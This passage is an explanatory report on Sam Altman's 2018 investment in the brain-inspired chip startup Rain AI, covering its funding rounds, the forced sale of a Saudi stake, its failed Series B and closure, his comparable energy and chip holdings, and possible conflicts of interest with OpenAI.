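# Sam Altman's personal investment in Rain AI and the company's funding rounds

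## Altman's 2018 investment in Rain and his public support for it

Rain AI was an American startup that tried to build computer chips modelled on the brain. Three people who had met at the University of Florida founded it in 2017 as Rain Neuromorphics, a name it kept until about 2023. Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, led Rain's first sizeable funding round in 2018. He was then president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme that funds and coaches startups, and Rain took part in it that year. The Information reported that OpenAI later signed a non-binding letter of intent to buy Rain's chips, and that link is the main reason people still ask about the investment. The size of Altman's stake does not seem to be public.

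### The company and its chip

Gordon Wilson, Rain's first chief executive, described the company's founding on the podcast AI and the Future of Work, shortly after Rain's 2022 fundraising. In the summer of 2017 he was studying mathematics. Jack Kendall had studied physics and chemical engineering, worked in a materials science laboratory and was teaching himself neuroscience and AI. The two knew each other from a student programming and machine learning club, which they had run one after the other. Kendall became chief technology officer, and the third founder, Juan Nino, became chief scientific adviser.

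Wilson and Kendall were 25 and had never worked for a chipmaker. One fund considering an investment in Rain accidentally left them on an internal email, where Wilson read that someone could not get past their having only bachelor's degrees. Having a well-known first backer was presumably worth more to them than the cash alone.

They wanted to make AI cheaper to run. A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, is a large web of simple units ("neurons") joined by adjustable connections ("synapses"). Developers usually simulate it on graphics processors, which keep the network's numbers in memory and fetch them for each calculation. Fetching them takes time and energy. Wilson estimated that computing this way was about a million times more expensive than in the brain, which runs on roughly 20 watts.

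Rain built the neural network as a physical circuit. Its chips were analog, using continuously varying voltages and currents rather than the ones and zeros of a digital chip. Their central component was the memristor, which can store a value as its electrical resistance. When a voltage is applied, the current through the memristor equals the voltage multiplied by the inverse of the resistance. When many memristors feed into one wire, their currents add up. Multiplying and adding are most of what a neural network does, so the chip can do the arithmetic where it stores the numbers, an approach called in-memory computing.

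Rain's design changed a good deal. Y Combinator's page about Rain describes a "Memristive Nanowire Neural Network" with more than ten million neurons per square centimetre, which was probably close to the design Altman backed in 2018. By February 2022 Rain was promoting a "Neuromorphic Processing Unit" with a training method called equilibrium propagation. The circuit first settles into a stable state, then settles again with its output nudged towards the right answer, and each synapse adjusts according to the difference between the two states. Rain said the new unit would use a thousandth of the energy of the best existing processors, but its announcement included no measurements.

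### How a startup stake works

An angel investor puts their own money into a young company, while a venture fund invests money it has collected from others, such as university endowments. A seed round is a startup's first sizeable sale of shares, or of rights to future shares. The larger rounds that follow are called Series A, Series B and so on. One investor usually leads a round by negotiating the terms, and often invests the most.

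The investor's percentage depends on the valuation, the price the company and its investors agree to put on the whole business. Suppose they agree that a hypothetical startup is worth $8 million before the round (the pre-money valuation), and the round raises $2 million. The company is then worth $10 million (the post-money valuation), and an angel who invested $1 million in the round owns 10% of it.

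If the company sells new shares two years later for $10 million at a post-money valuation of $50 million, the new investors own 20%. Everyone else's percentage shrinks by a fifth, which is called dilution, and the angel's stake falls to 8%. Dilution doesn't necessarily lose the angel money. Here, 8% of $50 million is $4 million, four times what the angel paid.

Calculating what percentage of a company an investor owns requires the valuation at the time and the terms of every later round, as well as the amount invested. Seed investors often buy a right to future shares, in which case a later round determines their percentage.

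### What is known of Altman's stake

Altman clearly invested in Rain, but sources differ on whether he did so before or after it joined Y Combinator. In the press release for its Series A, Rain Neuromorphics (2022) named Altman among its angel investors and said he had led the seed round in 2018, before the company joined Y Combinator. Rain was in Y Combinator's summer 2018 group, which would put his investment in roughly the first half of that year. Pulse 2.0's *Rain AI*, a company profile from May 2024, places the $5 million seed round led by Altman after Y Combinator. Rain's statement deserves more weight because it is explicit about the order, while the profile may just be loosely written. Both could also be right, because seed money often arrives in instalments.

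The order matters a little because, if Altman invested first, the programme he ran then admitted a company in which he already had money. He helped choose startups, and in the post announcing his successor as president, Altman (2019) recalled that he and Geoff Ralston, a fellow partner, often interviewed applicants together. It is not on record whether he interviewed Rain's founders or stayed out of the decision.

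The only figure for the amount Altman invested comes from Rain, not from Altman or a regulator. WIRED reported in December 2023, based on documents its reporters had seen, that Rain had told investors Altman had put more than $1 million into the company. A startup raising money has good reason to emphasize a famous backer, but misstating his investment to people about to buy shares would be a serious legal risk, and "more than $1 million" is a modest claim. The figure therefore seems believable as a minimum. It does not show how much more he invested, or whether he invested all of it in 2018.

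No known source gives the valuation at which Altman invested, so his percentage stake cannot be calculated. A million dollars would have bought 10% of Rain at a post-money valuation of $10 million, or 4% at $25 million. The Series A in 2022 would normally have diluted his stake.

The legal vehicle for the investment is also unknown. *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* (Mathews, 2023) described two vehicles Altman uses besides investing in his own name. He set up Hydrazine Capital, a venture firm, with his brother Jack in 2012, and Apollo Projects with his brothers. The university's endowment had put $105 million into Hydrazine's second fund, $75 million into its fourth and $18.7 million into Apollo Projects. The fourth fund dates from March 2023, too late for the 2018 investment, but an earlier one might have made it. In that case, some of the "more than $1 million"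 could have been other people's money, and they would have been due part of any profit. Rain's press release listed Altman under angel investment, apart from the institutional funds, which suggests he invested personally. This is weak evidence, because startups use the word "angel" loosely.

An American company that sells shares privately under the usual exemptions must file a short public notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of the first sale, according to the SEC's *What is a Form D and how do I file it?*. The company must report the size of the offering and the number of investors, but it does not have to name investors who are not also directors, officers or promoters of the company. A notice from Rain could therefore confirm the size of a round without establishing Altman's part in it.

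The fullest later disclosure of Altman's holdings came in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, with their values at the end of 2025. The nine companies reported in Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) included the fusion company Helion and the chipmaker Cerebras, but not Rain.

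Rain's absence from the list does not show that Altman had sold his shares. The list was limited to companies with OpenAI deals, and Rain may have been left out because OpenAI never bought its chips. That explanation is imperfect, because OpenAI did buy some of Rain's patents, as The Information reported when the startup had all but closed. The shares may also have become worthless, but that alone would not explain the omission, since the list included Reddit, in which Altman had already sold his stake. Nor does a small stake explain much, since the list included Cerebras, in which his stake was worth only $3.2 million.

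Two other events in 2026 could have revealed information about Rain but did not. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman on 8 May about possible conflicts of interest among his investments. The letter does not mention Rain, and the committee asked for OpenAI's conflict policies and a briefing, neither of which would necessarily list his holdings. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had confidentially filed the draft prospectus for its planned stock market listing, so outsiders could not read it at that point.

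### Altman's positions in 2018 and 2019

Throughout 2018, the year he invested in Rain, Altman's main job was president of Y Combinator, a post he had held since 2014. He was also co-chairman of OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, and still had that title in the Observer's article on his departure from Y Combinator, *Y Combinator’s 33-Year-Old President Is Leaving the Lucrative Startup World* (2019). News stories about Rain tend to call him "OpenAI CEO", which was his title when they were published but not when he invested.

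Somerville (2019) reported in *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator* that Y Combinator had announced on 8 March 2019 that Altman was stepping down as president to spend more time on AI and would remain as chairman. On 11 March, OpenAI (2019) announced a new for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, and listed Altman as its chief executive and a member of the nonprofit's board. VentureBeat reported that he "will serve as CEO of the new entity", which suggests the job was new. On 20 May, Altman announced that Ralston had taken over as president of Y Combinator and that he would stay on as an adviser. He did not mention the chairmanship.

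People who were there disagree about how willingly Altman left Y Combinator. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) quotes a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which reports that several Y Combinator partners had complained about Altman to the programme's founder, Paul Graham, by 2018. Graham afterwards told people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. Whatever the circumstances of his departure, Altman ran Y Combinator when he invested in Rain and when Rain went through the programme. He became OpenAI's chief executive some months later, in the year OpenAI signed its letter of intent.

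### The 2022 endorsements

Altman publicly supported Rain in February 2022, when the company announced its $25 million Series A. In Rain Neuromorphics' press release, he said he was excited by its progress on analog chips. The company had "taped out a working prototype" (sent the finished design to the factory) in 2021, he said, and most companies need much more capital to get that far. He said the technology "could vastly reduce the costs of creating powerful AI models", and he hoped it would one day help to enable "true artificial general intelligence", which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most tasks.

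*Chip designer mimicking brain, backed by Sam Altman, gets $25 million funding* (Lee, 2022) also quotes a comment Altman gave Reuters by e-mail. The comment matches the second half of the press release statement almost word for word, so the two are better read as one endorsement that appeared in two places than as separate judgments.

Altman's praise for the prototype is firmer than the rest, which he worded as a hope. The praise concerns something that had already happened, and a seed investor would be in a position to know how little money Rain had spent. Cheaper training of powerful models, the benefit Altman hoped for, was much further along Rain's roadmap than its first products. Wilson said on AI and the Future of Work that Rain would start with small models and fairly simple tasks, such as computer vision in devices without a power cord, and that many of the early customers it had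 in mind made autonomous machines. Rain was not initially targeting the big data centres where companies like OpenAI train their models.

Readers could see that Altman had a financial interest, since Rain said he had led the seed round and Lee called him an early backer. Neither mentioned OpenAI's letter of intent.

Evidence of his involvement after that is patchy. Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (30 November 2023) reported that it was unclear whether he was still active in Rain or what he then thought of its technology, and that he had not replied to requests for comment. Little can be inferred from his silence, because OpenAI's board had fired and reinstated him that month. An investor can also keep shares for years without being active in the company. An undated version of Rain AI's website, from after Kendall replaced Wilson as chief executive,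 still listed Altman first among its backers. In 2024 he was reportedly pitching the company to other investors.

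## Rain's funding rounds and investors, from seed money to closure

In late 2024, when Altman was reportedly pitching Rain, the company was seeking several times more money than it had raised in total. The highest known figure for its total funding is $53 million, from *Agents need faster chips*, a Cerebral Valley newsletter interview with two Rain employees. The interview is undated but is probably from early 2025, because it mentions R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January.

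Rain announced its 2022 round itself. The usual figure for the 2018 seed round comes from a press release that Epic Venture Partners (2024) issued when it invested in Rain. The planned Series B is known mainly from the New York Post's *Sam Altman seeks backers for AI chipmaker to challenge Nvidia*, published in November 2024.

| Date | Amount | Lead | Other investors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
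| 2018 | Seed, $5 million | Sam Altman | Several angels; Baidu's venture unit was a small backer | Epic Venture Partners |
| February 2022 | Series A, $25 million at $90 million pre-money | Prosperity7 | Buckley Ventures, Gaingels, Loup Ventures, Metaplanet, Pioneer Fund | Rain Neuromorphics; WIRED for the valuation |
| May 2024 | $8.1 million, part of a $25 million Series A extension | Not stated | Epic Venture Partners supplied the $8.1 million | Epic Venture Partners |
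| Planned for December 2024 | Series B, $150 million at about $600 million; failed | None known | None known | New York Post |

### The seed money

Altman led the $5 million seed round but probably did not supply most of it. If he invested only a little more than the $1 million Rain later reported to investors, his share was about a fifth.

Startup Intros' *Seed funding round for Rain AI raising $5M in August 2018* (2018), an entry in a funding database, lists six angel investors. They include David Petersen and Immad Akhund, who co-founded the financial technology company Mercury. Altman is not among them, so the list is either incomplete or includes his money under one of its venture firms. The venture unit of Baidu, the Chinese search company, was another small backer.

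A second database entry, Clay's *How Much Did Rain AI Raise?* (2025), dates the $5 million seed round to 23 August 2018 and lists an earlier seed round of unknown size on 22 May. The May round would fit Rain's account that Altman invested before Y Combinator's summer programme. But Clay also lists a "pre-seed" round three days after the $5 million seed round, when it should come before, so its dates are weak evidence. They may be when someone filed or announced a deal rather than when the money moved.

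Clay lists two more seed rounds, in April 2019 and July 2020, also without amounts. Rain probably did raise some money this way. It said in 2022 that all five of the smaller funds in its Series A were existing investors, and the stated $5 million is too small to account for everything it had raised by then.

### The Series A and its backers

Prosperity7, which led the $25 million round, was a $1 billion venture fund belonging to the investment arm of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Rain was valued at $90 million before the round, according to investor documents seen by WIRED. The new money brought that to $115 million, so the round's investors together bought about 22% of the company. Prosperity7's stake must have been smaller because the five existing funds also invested, but Rain did not publish the split.

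Metaplanet is the best known of those five funds, mostly because of its founder, Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. According to AIN (2024), a Ukrainian technology news site, the fund has invested in more than 160 companies, including SpaceX and the AI developers DeepMind and Anthropic. Epic later named Tallinn among Rain's backers without mentioning Metaplanet. He may have invested both personally and through the fund, or the two names may refer to a single investment.

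Rain also named several individuals who had invested at one time or another:

- Jeff Rothschild, a founding engineer at Facebook
- Oliver Cameron, then a vice president at the self-driving car company Cruise
- Amar Shah, the first chief executive of Wayve, another self-driving car company
- Scott Gray, a research engineer at OpenAI

A late version of Rain AI's website also lists Gray as an adviser. Daniel Gross, an entrepreneur who had sold the startup Cue to Apple, isn't on the 2022 list, but both Epic and the later website include him.

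Rain listed Altman among these people but did not say which round each had joined. The announcement therefore does not show that he bought more shares in the Series A, and no amount for such a purchase is known.

The New York Post nevertheless reported, citing unnamed sources, that Altman had been "a major investor in Rain AI's 2022 $25 million seed round". This confuses the 2018 seed round, which Altman led, with the $25 million Series A, which a Saudi fund led. The Post's sources may have known of a further investment by Altman in 2022 and been wrong only about the name of the round, but nothing else on record supports this.

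Other outlets repeated the mistake within days. GuruFocus' *Altman Raises Funds for Rain AI in Push to Rival Nvidia* (2024) calls Altman a "significant investor" in the supposed 2022 seed round, and TMTPost's *Sam Altman Seeks $150 Million for Rain AI to Challenge Nvidia* (2024) calls him a "primary investor". Both relied on the Post, so the three articles count as one piece of evidence. The error makes his investment look larger than the record supports and wrongly places it at a time when he was already running OpenAI.

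### The forced sale of the Saudi stake

Prosperity7 soon gave up its shares. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government body that reviews foreign investments for security risks, told the fund to undo the deal. Bloomberg reported the order on 30 November 2023, citing people familiar with the matter who said it came at some point in the previous year. CFIUS said it could not comment on transactions under review, so its reasons are not public. Bloomberg linked the case to wider American concern about Gulf funds with close ties to China, where Aramco had invested billions of dollars.

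The buyer was Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm, according to Bloomberg, which cited the data company PitchBook. Neither firm replied to Bloomberg's questions. Rain's website and Cerebral Valley later listed Grep VC as an investor in the company, so PitchBook was probably right.

Rain received no cash from the 2023 sale, because Grep VC bought existing shares and paid Prosperity7 for them. Rain had already raised money from Prosperity7 in 2022 by selling it new shares. Investors call a resale like the one in 2023 a secondary sale, and it dilutes nobody because it creates no new shares. Rain also did not have to return the money it had raised, as it would have if it had bought the shares back itself.

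Rain lost a rich shareholder when Prosperity7 sold its stake. A round's lead investor often contributes to the next one, and Prosperity7 could have afforded to. The price Grep VC paid is unknown. Even if it were published, it would be a doubtful guide to Rain's value, because a seller acting on a government order is in a poor position to bargain.

### The extension and the total raised

Rain's next announced funding came in May 2024, when Epic said it had invested $8.1 million as part of a $25 million extension of the Series A. In an extension, a company sells more shares under the name of an earlier round, often at a similar price, usually because it needs time and money before attempting a larger one. Neither Epic nor Rain disclosed the valuation.

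Epic attributed its investment to "accelerated customer demand". It said Rain was in talks to license its designs to semiconductor companies and operators of very large data centres. Rain planned to have a first chip ready for customers in 2025. William Passo was now chief executive. The company was also now developing a digital form of in-memory computing instead of the analog design that it had promoted and Altman had praised in 2022.

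Jean-Didier Allegrucci joined Rain in June 2024 after 17 years at Apple, where he eventually led nearly a thousand chip engineers. He later told Cerebral Valley that Rain's staff was "more or less a skeleton crew" when he arrived. This suggests that the extension was at least partly about rebuilding the company, whatever the demand from customers.

The published totals look inconsistent, but they can mostly be reconciled.

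According to documents WIRED saw, Rain had raised $33 million by April 2022. That is $3 million more than the $25 million Series A and the stated $5 million seed round combined. The small rounds that Clay lists for 2019 and 2020 are the most likely explanation for the difference.

Adding Epic's $8.1 million to the $33 million gives $41.1 million, which is consistent with Epic's statement in May 2024 that Rain had raised "over $40m". Clay also lists a $2.1 million round in August 2023, which would bring the total to $43.2 million. Either way, Rain had received little of the $25 million extension beyond Epic's part by May 2024. Clay's total of $40.2 million includes only the four rounds for which it lists an amount, so it leaves out the extra seed money.

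Cerebral Valley's figure of $53 million is about $12 million higher than the figure for May 2024. If it is right, Rain raised about $20 million after April 2022, more than half of it after Epic's announcement. The newsletter did not explain the number, which presumably came from Rain. The higher total would be consistent with new investors joining. Airbus Ventures and Liquid 2 Ventures appear in the newsletter's list and on a late version of Rain's website, but not among the funds Rain named in 2022. They may already have invested by then, however, because Rain ended its 2022 list with "among others".

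By the time of the interview, Rain had designed two test chips for the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture, and one of them, Puget Sound, was working. Rain planned to sell a separate data centre chip called Ocean Beach, which it expected to have on the market in 2026, a year later than the date Epic had given for a first chip.

### The failed Series B

Ocean Beach would have needed far more capital. The New York Post reported in November 2024 that Rain was about to seek $150 million in a Series B at a valuation of roughly $600 million. That valuation was about five times the company's value after its Series A, and the new money would have been nearly three times everything Rain had raised before.

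The Post reported that Altman was "personally pitching OpenAI investors", and quoted a source as saying that he had introduced Rain to "all his investors" for the round. The claim relies on one unnamed person, whom the Post described as having direct knowledge. OpenAI declined to comment and Rain did not reply in time. The claim is plausible, since an early shareholder gains if a large round succeeds, and angel investors commonly introduce startups to other investors. But no investor has publicly confirmed receiving such a pitch, and it isn't clear whether Altman argued for the deal or only made introductions.

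Dan Ives, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush, told the Post that Altman's backing was "a huge vote of confidence". The round was due to open in December 2024. By February 2025, however, Rain was having trouble raising money and was considering selling itself, its intellectual property or the services of its staff, as Stephanie Palazzolo reported for The Information in *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition* (2026).

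Rain reportedly also sought a $3 million bridge loan. A bridge loan funds a company until a larger deal closes, and the lender can often convert it into shares. Rain had hoped to raise $150 million in its Series B. A startup with investors ready to commit that much would not normally need to look for $3 million, so the round was probably in serious trouble by then.

Investors' reasons for holding back are not on record, but the price may well have been one of them. Rain wanted a valuation five times higher than in 2022, and its commercial chip was still a year or more away. The late version of its website still describes Rain as "a Series A company", which is further evidence that the larger round never closed.

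Rain laid off nearly all its employees in June 2025, according to Palazzolo. On 18 June, Intel announced that it had hired Allegrucci to run its AI chip engineering. OpenAI bought some of Rain's patents a few months later.

Y Combinator's directory lists Rain as "Acquired" but names no buyer. Palazzolo's sources described a failed search for a buyer followed by a sale of patents. "Acquired" may loosely describe that sale, and does not necessarily mean that investors sold at a profit.

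### What an early stake could have been worth

Altman's percentage is unknown, so this calculation illustrates how much was at stake using a hypothetical investor who paid $1 million in 2018 and owned 10% of Rain just before the Series A. It ignores the extension and any shares set aside for staff, and it assumes the $600 million was a post-money valuation, though the Post did not specify this.

| Stage | Share of Rain | Value of Rain | Paper value of the stake |
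|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, 2022 | 7.8% | $115 million | $9 million |
| Series B, had it closed | 5.9% | $600 million | $35 million |

Existing shareholders kept $90 million of a $115 million company at the Series A, which would reduce a 10% stake to 10% × 90/115, or 7.8%. At the Series B, existing shareholders would have kept $450 million of $600 million, reducing the stake to 7.8% × 450/600, or 5.9%. A stake that began at 5% would be worth half as much, or $4.5 million after the Series A and about $18 million after the Series B.

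The final figure depends on the assumptions. If the $600 million was a pre-money valuation, the 10% investor's stake would have been worth about $47 million. If it was a post-money valuation, but Rain had first raised $20 million in its extension at a pre-money valuation of $115 million, the stake would have been worth about $30 million.

But nobody ever paid these prices for the stake. An early investor can turn a paper value into money only by finding a buyer or waiting for the company to be sold or go public. The $35 million figure depended on a funding round that never happened.

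When a company closes, its remaining cash and the proceeds from selling its assets go first to creditors, such as lenders, suppliers and employees owed wages. Shareholders divide the rest. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares with a liquidation preference, which entitles them to get their original investment back before founders and staff receive anything for their shares. In some companies all preferred shareholders rank equally, and in others the latest investors are paid first.

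Suppose Rain's remaining assets brought in $5 million and it owed $3 million, leaving $2 million for investors who had put in $53 million. If they all ranked equally, each would recover less than four cents on the dollar, and the angel who had invested $1 million would get about $38,000. If the latest investors ranked first, they would take all $2 million and the angel would get nothing. Rain's actual debts, the ranking of its shares and the price OpenAI paid for the patents are all unknown.

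## How Rain compares with Altman's other hardware and energy investments

Any loss Altman took on Rain was small compared with his energy holdings. His stake in the fusion company Helion was worth about $1.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to the list of holdings that Musk's lawyer showed in court on 12 May 2026. His stake in Cerebras, a chipmaker like Rain, was worth $3.2 million.

Reuters also reported values of $633 million for the financial software company Stripe and $258 million for Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. Helion made up about two-thirds of the four amounts combined. The other five companies on the list were Reddit, the device maker Humane, the drug developer Formation Bio and two software companies, Lattice and Software Applications.

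Rain may also be missing from the list because Altman held his shares through a fund that the list left out, or because the compilers did not count a non-binding letter and a patent purchase as doing business. Oklo, a nuclear company he chaired for about a decade, is not among the nine either, so the list is a poor guide to his chip and energy holdings.

### Helion

Helion is trying to generate electricity from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the sun. No company has yet done this commercially, and Helion had no revenue as of May 2026. Altman was friends with the founders and testified that he first invested in 2015. He became chairman that year, shortly after recruiting the company into Y Combinator, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Helion resembles Rain in that both worked on unproven hardware, joined Y Combinator under Altman and received an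 early investment from him.

The resemblance ended in 2021, when Altman personally invested $375 million, three-quarters of a $500 million round. He probably supplied about a fifth of Rain's seed round, which was one-hundredth the size.

Altman confirmed in court that he owned roughly a third of Helion. GeekWire valued the stake more precisely at about $1.65 billion, which is 31% of Helion's $5.4 billion valuation in its January 2025 round. The court list therefore seems to have used a valuation that was almost a year old.

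*Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Helion raised $465 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion, including the new cash. That valued the existing shares at about $15 billion, up from $5.4 billion. If Altman kept all of his shares and bought no more, his stake was worth about $4.6 billion on paper. This estimate ignores any other new shares, such as those for staff.

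Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, and its first plant, Orion, is under construction in Washington state. In September 2026, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company was hedging on when it would sell fusion power. A week later, *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) described the Microsoft timeline as uncertain, even as Helion added $35 million to its June round. The US government planned to invest a further $175 million, according to *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish article that cites the Financial Times. Helion had no trouble raising money, but most of Altman's paper wealth in it depends on fusion power plants, which nobody has yet built.

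Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion. In 2024 the companies signed an agreement that gave OpenAI an opportunity to buy power in the future, but by May 2026 OpenAI had neither bought nor received any. Altman knew of a second agreement, from March 2026, but said he was not familiar with its details. He left Helion's board that month, as the two companies explored a larger deal.

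### Oklo

Oklo designs small fission reactors, which split heavy nuclei as today's nuclear power stations do. Altman had been its chairman since 2015, according to *Oklo, an Advanced Fission Technology Company, to Go Public via Merger*, a July 2023 press release on the website of the venture capital firm DCVC. It isn't clear how much he paid for his shares.

The merger was with AltC, a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) that Altman had founded with Michael Klein, a former Citigroup executive. A SPAC has no business of its own. It sells shares on the stock market, holds the cash in trust and looks for a private company to merge with. The private company gets the cash and a stock market listing without a conventional public offering, and the SPAC's shareholders get part of the merged company.

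Altman was chairman of Oklo and chief executive of AltC, so he held senior positions on both sides of the deal. The founders of a SPAC such as AltC usually receive some of its shares very cheaply. He may therefore have gained Oklo shares through AltC as well as through his earlier investment.

S&P Global reported that the deal valued Oklo at $850 million before the new money and could have brought in up to $500 million. When shareholders approved it in May 2024, AltC expected it to deliver $306 million (AltC, 2024). SPAC shareholders can normally take their cash back instead of staying invested, which probably explains most of the shortfall.

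Altman chaired Oklo for less than a year after it went public. A footnote in Oklo's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, dates his resignation from the board to 22 April 2025 but gives no reason. A likely reason is that he wanted to clear the way for a deal with OpenAI, as he did at Helion eleven months later.

Altman's current holding in Oklo is uncertain. Oklo's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2025), filed on the day he left, lists the shares owned by directors, senior executives and anyone with more than 5% of the company, but neither that table nor the 2026 one includes him. Directors and owners of more than 10% must report their trades, but he has apparently been neither since he resigned.

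The tables do imply an upper limit on Altman's holding. Five per cent of Oklo was about 8.7 million shares in April 2026. Earnings Feed's *OKLO*, a page of market data, lists a share price of $22.68 on 2 December 2026, so a holding just under the limit would have been worth about $197 million. Altman may own far less than that, or nothing.

At the end of 2025, the date of the court list, the same number of shares would have been worth about $624 million, based on the price of $71.76 implied by Oklo's figures for its executives' unvested shares. The price has since fallen by more than two-thirds.

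### Cerebras

Cerebras is the closest match to Rain, because both companies set out to reduce the time and energy spent moving data. Rain wanted to do the arithmetic inside the memory. Cerebras makes a single chip, about the size of a dinner plate, from a whole silicon wafer, with memory and processors side by side. Chipmakers normally cut a wafer into many small chips, and data has to travel between them.

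Cerebras spent nearly $200 million over three years developing that chip before its first product in 2019, according to *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. That is almost four times as much as Rain is known to have raised in total.

In January 2026 Cerebras signed a $10 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing capacity until 2028. The contract covers machines that can draw 750 megawatts of electricity. Cerebras listed on the stock market in May. The $3.2 million figure for Altman's stake predates both events, so the stake has probably been worth more since, if he kept it. It is hard to say how much more, partly because reports of Cerebras' market value around the listing range from $60 billion to nearly $95 billion.

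OpenAI's interest in Cerebras is separate from Altman's personal stake and much larger. 虎嗅网 reported that OpenAI had lent Cerebras $1 billion and received warrants to buy about 12% of its shares at almost no cost. At a market value of $60 billion, 12% would be worth about $7 billion.

Cerebras' share price depends heavily on OpenAI. In early autumn 2026, the shares fell 20% in a week after OpenAI chose Nvidia's processors for a fast version of one of its models. The following Monday, they rose by more than 10% at one point after Altman publicly called Cerebras a close partner, 杨 reported in *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”* for a Chinese financial news site. A 10% rise adds $320,000 to the value of a $3.2 million stake.

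### Cost and value side by side

News stories often list the amount Altman invested in one company alongside the current value of his stake in another. The table shows amounts invested and current values separately.

| Company | Money Altman put in | Value of his stake, end of 2025 | Business with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | More than $1 million | Unknown, probably little or nothing | Non-binding letter of intent; sale of some patents |
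| Helion | At least $375 million | About $1.65 billion | Power agreements in 2024 and 2026 |
| Oklo | Unknown | Unknown, probably under about $624 million | None on the court list |
| Cerebras | Unknown | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing contract |

Altman put up to 375 times as much into Helion as into Rain. The ratio would still be about 75 if he had supplied Rain's whole $5 million seed round.

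The price Altman paid for his Cerebras shares isn't public. Unless they had lost value by the end of 2025, he paid at most $3.2 million, which is a small amount for him and in the same range as his investment in Rain.

In late 2024, when its prospects looked best, Rain hoped for a valuation of about $600 million. At that price, the entire company would have been worth little more than a third of what Altman's Helion stake was worth a year later.

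Helion is not necessarily the better investment per dollar, though. Altman's stake at the end of 2025 was worth at most 4.4 times what he had put in, since the $375 million excludes whatever he invested before 2021. Early investors in small companies often hope for much more than that, because most of their other companies will fail, as Rain did.

### Tigris, the separate chip plan

Altman also tried to start his own chip company, separate from Rain. In the weeks before OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, he was seeking billions of dollars for the venture, code-named Tigris, according to unnamed sources quoted in *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (Ludlow and Vance, 2023). He had discussed Tigris and a separate hardware device with SoftBank, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund and the Abu Dhabi investor Mubadala, among others.

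Tigris did not yet exist as a company. Altman wanted it to make chips like Google's Tensor Processing Units, which specialize in large AI workloads, and to compete with Nvidia on price. The chips would also have lowered OpenAI's cost of running ChatGPT. Rain was already six years old and had originally aimed at small, low-power devices.

Rain and Tigris are easy to confuse because both involved Altman, AI chips and Gulf money, and Bloomberg reported the forced sale of a Saudi stake in Rain eleven days after the Tigris story. But Rain's Saudi investor was Prosperity7, not the sovereign wealth fund that Altman approached about Tigris. A year later, the New York Post ran an article about Rain under a headline that could also have described Tigris, about Altman seeking backers for a chipmaker to challenge Nvidia.

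### One strategy or many separate bets

Altman explained why he backs both energy and computing when the Oklo merger was announced, saying that the most important inputs to a great future were "abundant intelligence and abundant energy". Confino (2023), in Fortune, also presented Oklo's listing as a step towards a future of AI and cheap clean power. Altman's hope in 2022 that Rain would make AI cheaper fits this reasoning.

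Altman had an obvious interest in saying so in July 2023, when he was promoting a merger to investors, but the energy half of the claim is believable. He became chairman of both Helion and Oklo in 2015, years before OpenAI needed nearly as much electricity as it does now, and stayed for about a decade at each. He also put $375 million into Helion after becoming chairman. An investor who was only collecting promising startups would probably not have put so much money into a single fusion company.

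There is much less evidence that Altman had a chip strategy before 2023. His stakes in Rain and Cerebras were small, and nothing suggests that he had a role at either comparable to his chairmanships in energy. The two companies were also developing very different chip designs. He had far more money in Stripe, which has little to do with chips or power, than in either. The Rain and Cerebras investments look typical of a startup investor who met hundreds of founders and wrote many modest cheques, some to companies in his own programme.

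The court list can easily mislead, because Musk's side included only companies that had done business with OpenAI. That selection at least partly explains why nearly every company on it seems useful to OpenAI, as a supplier, a customer or a source of data. A full list of Altman's investments, including the failures, would be a fairer test.

Altman's private investments have become harder to separate from OpenAI's needs, and one he made simply because he liked a startup can become relevant to his job years later. He testified that securing energy and computing power takes up "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI. GeekWire cited a Wall Street Journal report that in summer 2025 he approached the rocket maker Stoke Space, in which his family office has invested, about working with OpenAI on data centres in space.

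Altman probably did not regard Rain as his main answer to the cost of AI chips. He backed it before he ran OpenAI, and the amount was small for him even then. He could have put far more into it after 2018, as he did with Helion. When he pursued chips on a large scale in 2023, he tried to found a new company.

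## Whether the stake was a conflict of interest

A person has a conflict of interest when a private interest could influence a decision they make on someone else's behalf, whether or not they take advantage of it. In that sense Altman had a conflict in 2019, the year he became OpenAI's chief executive and OpenAI agreed in principle to buy chips from Rain AI, which he partly owned. It is harder to tell whether he handled the conflict properly, because OpenAI's internal records of the deal are not public and the lawsuit and inquiries of 2026 were mostly about his larger investments.

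### OpenAI's dealings with Rain

In 2019 OpenAI signed a letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips when they became available. That was ten times Rain's seed round and almost as much as the highest known figure for Rain's total funding. The letter was not binding, and a person with knowledge of the agreement told The Information that it also depended on a successful pilot of the chips.

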